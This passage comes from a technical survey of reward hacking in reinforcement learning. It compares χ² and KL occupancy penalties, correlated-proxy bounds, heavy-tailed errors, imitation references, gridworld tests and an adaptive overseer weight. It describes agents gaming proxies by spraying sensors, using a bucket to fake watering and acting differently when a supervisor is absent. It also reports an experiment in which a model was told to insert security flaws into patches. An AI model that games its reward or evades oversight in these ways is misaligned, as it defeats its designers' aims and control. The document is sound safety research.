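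Optimising the two objectives can still produce different policies. Suppose one policy gains 0.5 on the proxy with a χ² of 0.25, and another gains 0.96 with a χ² of 1.44. The original bound is higher for the second policy (0.30 against 0.25), while the max-min bound is higher for the first (0.40 against 0.34). The max-min penalty subtracts $\tilde G^2$ from χ², so it penalises only movement that does not raise the proxy, and the first policy has none.

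An adversary with this much freedom may choose rewards that nobody would have. The paper therefore adds a version in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars, with non-negative weights. The worst-case weights show the designer which features the policy neglects. But this version doesn't protect anything people care about that is missing from the list of features.

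### States the reference policy never visits

Both bounds apply only if the policy stays within the states that the reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in any other state, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low there. χ² is also infinite for any policy that visits such a state.

A designer could satisfy this condition formally by having the reference policy occasionally take a random action. Every reachable state would then have some occupancy, and χ² would be finite. But the bound would still be useless if the agent spent 1% of its time in a state that the reference policy occupies one billionth of the time. χ² would be about 100,000, and at a correlation of 0.8 the agent would need a proxy gain of 190 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed anything.

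### Nobody knows the correlation

To compute the penalty weight, the designer needs the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which nobody has written down. Guessing too low is safe because both bounds rise with the correlation, but guessing too high can lead to a loss. If the designer in the worked case assumes 0.8 and the correlation is actually 0.5, the supposedly guaranteed gain of 0.14 becomes a possible loss of 0.06.

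One remedy is to have people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compare their scores with the proxy. This works for common states but can miss the rare ones that matter most. Suppose the sample correctly shows a correlation of 0.8 for ordinary states, but one state in a million is a disaster, with a true reward 1,000 standard deviations below average and an ordinary proxy reward. Including that state doubles the variance of the true reward and lowers the correlation to 0.57, so the guarantee in the worked case no longer holds. A sample of 10,000 states has about a 1% chance of containing such a state.

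*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the best correlation value. It tests several and keeps the one whose policy has the best worst-case return. The chosen values range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This finds a setting that does well on the method's own measure, but it does not estimate how well the proxy matches what people want.

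### Real improvements that the bound cannot certify

Even with a known correlation and full coverage, the bound may never rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can happen for every correlation between 0 and 1. Their construction is especially simple at 0.5, where a delivery robot can illustrate it. On a third of days, the lift is broken and the robot can do nothing. On the other days, the reference policy picks route A or route B with equal probability.

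| | Route A | Route B | Lift broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days, reference policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of days, always route A | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| True reward, first possibility | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| True reward, second possibility | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Always taking route A raises the proxy return by a third of a point. Under the first possible true reward, it also raises the true return, by two thirds of a point, or 0.82 standard deviations. But the theorem's bound is −0.60 and the max-min bound is −0.41. Taking a smaller step towards route A shrinks these numbers in proportion but doesn't change their signs, so an agent with the suggested penalty weight stays with the reference policy.

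The second possible reward shows why caution is reasonable. It has the same mean, variance and correlation with the proxy as the first, but the same change lowers it by a third of a point, or 0.41 standard deviations. The designer's measurements can't distinguish the two rewards, so the designer would have to learn something more, such as how people feel about route B, to certify the improvement.

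Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any positive correlation, there are environments where the bound is positive and maximising it gives the best possible true return. In their example, the proxy and true rewards agree wherever the agent has a choice and disagree only in states it cannot influence. A proxy's usefulness therefore depends on where its errors are, which the correlation alone does not measure.

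### A promise about the average

The theorem protects the average true reward, and an average can rise while something in it gets worse. In the worked case, the shift in occupancy has length 0.5, of which 0.4 points along the proxy. That leaves 0.3 in other directions. Suppose a vase is broken 1% of the time under the reference policy, and that its condition is uncorrelated with the proxy. The agent could then raise the broken share by up to

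$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.03$$

The vase would break 4% of the time instead of 1%, while the true return would still rise by at least 0.14 standard deviations. If people care about the vase, the other improvements outweigh the extra breakage. A designer who uses the penalty to prevent side effects may want a guarantee about the vase itself, which the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem also doesn't cover any single run, or how gains and losses fall on different people.

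The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy. If that policy is poor, an agent can meet the guarantee and still perform badly. Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary that, when the reference policy is already close to the best possible, the trained policy falls short of the best by at most the reference policy's shortfall minus the bound.

### Why χ² restrains rare states more than KL

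The proof uses χ² because its starting assumption allows a true reward with a standard deviation of 1 to be extremely low in a rare state. If the reference policy spends a share $p$ of its time in that state, the reward there can be about $1/\sqrt{p}$ standard deviations below average. The penalty has to grow just as fast to cover that risk.

The agent in the table spends 1% of its time in one rare state and divides the rest as the reference policy does.

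| Reference policy's share of time in the state | Density ratio | KL | √χ² | Most true reward the agent can lose (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 0.059 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.00001% | 100,000 | 0.105 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The last two columns agree exactly, because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is the largest change in return that the shift can cause under any reward of unit variance. Over the same range, the possible loss grows more than a hundredfold while KL grows only about sevenfold, because KL averages only the logarithm of the density ratio.

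KL does limit the damage if the true reward is bounded. By Pinsker's inequality, the return can fall by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ times the range of the reward, so with a KL of 0.02 it can fall by at most a tenth of the range. This bound is reassuring only if the range is not much larger than everyday differences in reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues also proposed χ², in mostly theoretical work in 2024, as a better-founded replacement for KL when training on human preferences.

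### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail badly when extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Financial returns are a familiar example. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any level of proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that level while staying within the limit.

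The proof builds such a policy by making outcomes above a threshold $t$ occur with probability roughly $1/t$. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |
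| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

The proxy gain stays at about 1.5 while KL shrinks towards zero. If the error is unrelated to the true reward, the true reward does not improve, so the training is useless but harmless. The policy does harm when the true reward has a heavy tail on the bad side, because the same construction applied to disasters lowers the true return by a fixed amount while adding almost no KL.

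Kwa and colleagues point out that KL has this weakness even when it is measured on state occupancy rather than on actions. In the table, χ² grows without limit, so penalising it removes the weakness. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a small χ² means a small change in the expected value of any reward with finite variance. If the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^{1.5}$, its variance is infinite, and χ² also shrinks to zero along such a sequence of policies. The correlation is then undefined, so the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply.

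A KL penalty works much better with light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain in reward then goes to zero as KL does. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero.

Assuming that the error is independent of the true reward is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a case where the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but varies only when the outcome is mediocre. Selecting for the highest proxy reward then selects mediocre outcomes, because only their proxy reward can exceed their true reward.

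They tested two open language reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On responses written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the model greatly overrated. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently.

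The theorem shows only that these policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to reach other policies. They worry more about training that holds KL at a target value. A designer can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, but capped rewards give a trading agent no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### When the reference policy is an imitation

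Developers often trust a person's policy but cannot use it as the reference, so they use a model that imitates people instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the person.

Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but the imitation takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the person from the imitation is only 0.01, the kind of small value imitation training is meant to achieve. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes. The corresponding χ² divergences are also 0.01, zero and infinite. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues still holds, but it compares the agent with the imperfect imitation rather than with the person.

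The main result of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator has no data on how the person would react. It must give some weight to the explanation "acts normally until this event, then maximises the reward", because a short program can describe it. If that program is $\Delta$ bits longer than a normal explanation, its relative weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking and add only about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence in total, however long it then runs.

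More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

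With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half a point. After a few silences, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to further silence, so the first few used most of the budget and the rest used little. With a budget of 10, the agent learned to stay silent less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to the trained agent's in 89% of comparisons at the larger budget and 85% at the smaller one.

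With a KL of 10, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers behave like this even that often. They conclude that developers should watch the total KL over a conversation, not the average per token, because the same total KL allowed an equal or larger share of silence in longer conversations.

χ² would have made this switch far more expensive. If each conversation counts as one outcome, always doing something with a probability of 1 in 22,000 gives a χ² of about 22,000. With a correlation of 0.8, the agent would need a proxy gain of about 89 standard deviations to make up for it. Cohen and colleagues did not test χ², but they did analyse total variation and found it worse than KL. Under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that are optimal for the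 proxy, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

One remedy changes the imitator instead of the distance measure. A pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. With high probability the true explanation is in the set, so the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any upper limit on the agent's KL from this imitator then also holds for its KL from the person. The same is true of χ², because lowering the reference probabilities can only raise the density ratio.

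The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. An earlier proof shows that these requests become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute a pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a small group of models instead where mistakes could be catastrophic.

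## When does the penalty block good changes as well as bad ones?

The guarantees in the last section protect against the agent doing worse than its reference policy. But designers train an agent to do better than that policy, and a much better policy may be as far from the reference as a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues raised an early form of this objection with their example of a chemical plant, where no penalty weight could make the plant both productive and safe.

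To see when a usable weight exists, compare three policies: the reference policy, a good policy and a hacking policy. Let $J_F$, $J_G$ and $J_H$ be their proxy returns, and let $D_G$ and $D_H$ be the distances of the last two from the reference. The penalised objective has to rank the good policy above both of the others:

$$J_G - \lambda D_G > J_F \qquad \text{and} \qquad J_G - \lambda D_G > J_H - \lambda D_H$$

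Suppose the hacking policy has the highest proxy return and the reference policy the lowest. The second inequality then requires the hacking policy to be further away than the good one, and together they give

$$\frac{J_H - J_G}{D_H - D_G} < \lambda < \frac{J_G - J_F}{D_G}$$

Some weight satisfies both inequalities exactly when

$$\frac{J_G - J_F}{D_G} > \frac{J_H - J_F}{D_H}$$

The good policy must therefore gain more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hacking policy. The true reward does not appear in this condition.

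Suppose a robot waters a garden and can divide its time freely among three activities. Its proxy reward comes from a moisture sensor, which it can spray directly.

| | Watering can | Hose | Spraying the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy's share of time | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| True reward per step | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy reward per step | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The two rewards have a correlation of 0.19 under the reference policy, so the proxy is weak but still meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The good policy always uses the hose, and the hacking policy always sprays the sensor. Their distances from the reference, measured by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, are 4.36 and 9.95 respectively. The good policy beats the reference only if $\lambda$ is below 0.21 and beats the hacking policy only if $\lambda$ is above 0.36, so no weight satisfies both conditions. With KL, the limits are 0.31 and 1.24, so again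 no weight works.

A usable weight exists if the reference policy sprays the sensor rarely enough. If the hose's share of steps stays at 5%, the sensor's share must be below about 0.5% for $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and below about one step in 11,000 for KL.

### A test in four gridworlds

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski checked the two inequalities in four gridworlds:

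- **Box Moving:** the agent should move a box upwards, but it can earn 5 points by pressing a cell at the bottom, and getting there moves the box down.
- **Absent Supervisor:** the shortest route crosses a cell that costs the agent reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. The true reward counts the cost every time.
- **Tomato Watering:** a bucket makes every tomato look watered.
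- **Rocks and Diamonds:** each diamond delivered earns 1 point per step and each rock loses 1, but a switch makes the rocks appear to earn 10.

For each of ten random seeds, they trained a reference policy in a safe version without the loophole, a hacking policy on the observed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then made the policies random in two ways. Softmax gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, while ε-greedy takes a random action with 5% probability and the highest-valued action otherwise. They estimated occupancies and returns from 1,000 runs of each policy. The table gives the share of seeds in which some positive weight satisfied both inequalities.

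| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A usable weight existed in 42 of the 160 comparisons. Even where most seeds had one, it may have differed between seeds, so a designer could not necessarily choose a single weight in advance.

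The condition on reward per unit of distance may explain why the environments differ. In Rocks and Diamonds, a rock appears to earn ten times as much as a diamond, so the hacking policy would have to be many times further from the reference than the good one. In Absent Supervisor, the agent already learns in the safe version to go round the cell that reduces its reward, so the good policy is probably close to the reference.

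Changing the method of adding randomness moved the Box Moving result from 0% to 60%. The method affects how often the reference policy reaches the loophole by chance, and the density ratio depends on that frequency. An estimate from 1,000 runs is least reliable in states that the reference policy almost never enters.

The test ranks three fixed policies, but training with the penalty can find a fourth. In the garden, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives a weight of 0.36. The best policy under the $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty then uses the hose 62% of the time and sprays the sensor for the other 38%. Its true return is 1.24, compared with 1.04 for the reference policy and 2 for the good one, so the penalty helps even though no weight selects the good policy. The KL penalty does much worse, since no weight raises the true return above 1.05.

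Passing the test would not guarantee success either, because training could find another reward hack that gains more per unit of distance. The four gridworlds are also small and contain deliberate loopholes, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere.

### Two results on watering tomatoes

Tomato watering is also one of the tasks where Laidlaw and colleagues had the most success. Their $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty on state-action pairs raised the true reward from 5.86 for the reference policy to 9.17. Both studies use versions of the same gridworld, but in the later test a usable penalty weight existed in at most 30% of seeds.

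Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with the penalty and tested whether they beat the reference policy, while Opryshko and colleagues examined whether the penalised objective ranks one particular policy first. That policy may not be the best available, and in the Laidlaw study an agent trained directly on the true reward scored 8.54, less than the agent trained with the penalty.

The reference policies also differ. In the earlier study, the reference already earned over two thirds as much as the agent trained on the true reward, so an improved policy did not have to differ much from it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng measured a true return of 5.96 and a proxy return of 6.37 for the reference policy in this task. The gap implies that the policy sometimes stands in the spot that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The later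 test used a policy trained in a world without the bucket and placed in the full version without training there. Such a policy has not learned to visit the bucket, which should help the penalty work, but it may also be further from good behaviour in the full version. Nobody has run both reference policies in the same version of the task, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the choice of reference policy.

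### Screening each new experience

Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative that does not penalise distance. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, decides whether the agent should learn from each new step of experience, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent keeps two estimates, a model that predicts the reward and a value function that predicts later rewards. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method does the following:

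1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without. In the gridworlds this was usually 5,000 updates.
2. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current estimates, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the experience if the first copy scores at least as well as the second. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

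In Rocks and Diamonds, for example, a copy that learns from the switch starts delivering rocks. Rocks are still bad under the current reward model, so that copy scores lower and the agent never learns from the switch. A good policy can be any distance from the starting one, as long as it is estimated to be good.

If those estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, the check rejects any experience that would make the first copy's true return more than $2\varepsilon$ lower than the second's, and accepts any that would make it more than $2\varepsilon$ higher. But nothing ensures that $\varepsilon$ is small.

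Agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks built with the MuJoCo physics simulator. In one robot task, an arm has to reach a target but can earn 50 extra points by holding still in one small region for 15 steps. In the other two, a running robot earns reward for movements that make a sensor malfunction. Ordinary agents found and pursued these bonuses.

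The comparison with an occupancy penalty slightly favours the check, because in the tomato task the check worked only when the copies ran in a model that showed which tomatoes were really watered, and the penalty was calculated without that information. A simpler method froze the reward model after the first phase of training and let the agent learn from its predictions, with no check. It matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The clearest evidence for the check comes from the Absent Supervisor task, where the simpler method failed badly.

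The method also needs trustworthy initial data. The gridworld agents first trained in the safe versions, while the robots used data from random movements, which almost never triggered the bonuses. Without this phase, the check did nothing. In Box Moving, 300 training steps were enough for all ten seeds. Opryshko and colleagues say that their method needs no safe reference policy, but the hack-free data similarly shows the agent what the designer wants. If the data already contains the flaw, the check doesn't catch it. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent collects boosts instead of following the track. Once the reward model has learned that boosts are good, the check has no basis for rejecting them.

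Training also takes longer. It took 135 minutes instead of 75 for the arm, and 272 instead of 65 for the slowest robot. In all but one task, the copies ran in the true environment, which would be impossible for a robot working in a house. In Box Moving, a learned model of the environment worked equally well.

### Choosing the weight before training

Even when a usable weight exists, the designer has to find it. A common approach is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the steps are too coarse, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

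In the garden, a robot with a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ penalty copies the reference policy at any weight above 0.37, so the penalty blocks good changes as well as bad ones. The robot's true return improves only at weights between about 0.28 and 0.37. A designer who starts at 0.4 and halves the weight to 0.2 skips this range, and the robot then spends about 98% of its time spraying the sensor.

A grid search tries many penalty weights and keeps the best, so it needs a way to compare them. Laidlaw and colleagues tried weights from 1 down to 0.01 standard deviations of the proxy reward in most tasks, and chose the one that gave the highest true reward. This shows how well the penalty can work when its weight is well chosen. A designer who could measure the true reward of every trained agent would need a proxy less, though measuring a few finished agents is easier than scoring every step of training.

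The designer can instead calculate the weight as $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which requires the correlation $r$. Liu and colleagues tested this formula with nine values of $r$ from 0.1 to 0.9. They compared it with the same penalty at a tuned weight and with their own max-min method. For the max-min method, they chose the $r$ that gave the best worst-case return. The table gives true returns, with traffic and insulin in thousands.

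| Task | Reference policy | Formula, worst to best of nine | Tuned weight | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.00 | −1.11 to −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.49 to −11.45 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin | −79.7 | −94.4 to −50.9 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 0.11 to 0.84 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

In the tomato task, the formula failed at every correlation tested, with results worse than both the reference policy's and the 2.35 that Laidlaw and colleagues report without any penalty. Too high a weight should have kept the agent near the reference, while too low a weight should have let it hack the reward in the usual way. Errors in the density ratio are a plausible cause. Both methods estimate this ratio with a neural network that learns during training to tell the agent's states from those of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained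 this network too little.

This method of choosing $r$ doesn't use the true reward, so a real designer could apply it, but it can miss a better setting. For insulin it chose 0.9, which gave a true return of −48.2 thousand, while 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand. This may be partly because each policy's worst case assumes its own value of $r$. A higher $r$ allows fewer harmful rewards, so the method does not judge all policies against the same set of rewards. The choice of $r$ matters, since at 0.5 the insulin agent scored −125.1 thousand, far below the reference policy.

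If people have scored a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for the correlation and using its lower end.

### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

Overman and Bayati avoid choosing a weight in advance. The designer picks an acceptable rate of harm $\alpha$, and the system adjusts the weight as it observes what happens. At each step, a main agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness $U(s,a)$. One of them is a cautious action $a_0$, which the method assumes to be harmless. A group of overseers, which can be weaker models, gives each action a score $q_i(s,a)$. The system then takes the action that maximises

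$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

This has the form of attainable utility preservation. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

With a target of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, one full loss raises the weight by 0.285 and one safe action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to offset one harmful one, which is a harm rate of 1 in 20, or 5%.

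Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight high enough that the system always takes the cautious action. Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 3 and the weight starts at zero, the second term is $11/n$, or about 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one chosen by an adversary.

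The test used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch was the cautious action. When writing the highest-effort patch, the model had a 50% chance of being told to include a security flaw. Ten reviewers, each a separate call to the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing four random files from the project.

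For comparison, the last column of the table shows the calculated average number of issues that would be solved if a weighted coin toss chose between the highest-effort and lowest-effort patches, at the same rate of flawed patches.

| Target rate | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
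| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to the target, but it hardly separated good patches from bad ones. At a target of 5%, it solved only about two more issues out of 300 than the coin toss would. The guarantee holds even if the overseers can't recognise harm, because the weight rises after each loss until the system acts cautiously often enough. In that case, the system meets its target by taking fewer good actions as well as fewer bad ones.

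The separation was better in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and separate calls to the same model counted the ethical violations in each action. Always taking the cautious action earned 35.0 points, and ignoring the overseers earned 54.0 with a violation rate of 21.5%. With a target violation rate of 15%, the agent earned 55.5 points at an actual rate of 12.7%. A coin toss would have earned about 46. With a target of 5%, the actual rate was 6.2%, and the agent did no better than a coin toss.

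Overman and Bayati note that the method is better suited to limiting the long-run rate of harm than to preventing very rare catastrophes, because the weight rises only after a loss. The method also has to observe each loss, although the proof allows for some noise and delay. It would be harder to use with an occupancy penalty. Their system can apply a new weight to its next choice, but an occupancy penalty shapes the whole policy, so the agent would need more training after every change in the weight.

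### Updating the reference policy in stages

If a good policy is too far from the reference policy to reach at once, the designer could approach it in stages by training an agent with the penalty, checking it, making its policy the new reference and repeating. No published study seems to have tested this with an occupancy penalty, but the examples above show how it could help or fail.

The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues carries over from one stage to the next only if the proxy still correlates with the true reward under each new reference policy. In the garden, the first stage raises the true return from 1.04 to 1.24. But the new reference policy spends 62% of its time using the hose and 38% spraying the sensor, and the proxy ranks spraying the sensor higher even though it is worse, so the correlation falls from 0.19 to −1. A second stage with the same weight leads the robot to spray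 the sensor all the time, and the true return drops to zero.

A check between stages can prevent this. If people watch the first robot and keep only the recordings in which it uses the hose, the next reference policy is already the good one. The designer therefore has to check both what the agent does and whether its true return has risen, and measure the correlation again at every stage.

Small side effects can also accumulate. Suppose a vase is broken 1% of the time under the original reference policy, and each stage may shift the vase's condition by a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of up to 0.3 from the previous stage. Over five stages, that figure can rise from 1% to 4%, 10%, 19%, 31% and 44%. The final policy is then more than fourteen times the single-stage limit away from the original.

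A second penalty, measured against the original reference policy, would stop this drift. If it covered all of the agent's behaviour, though, it would again block good policies that are far from the original. The designer could apply it only to things the task should never change, such as the vase, and let the other reference policy change, but this would protect only what the designer thought to list.
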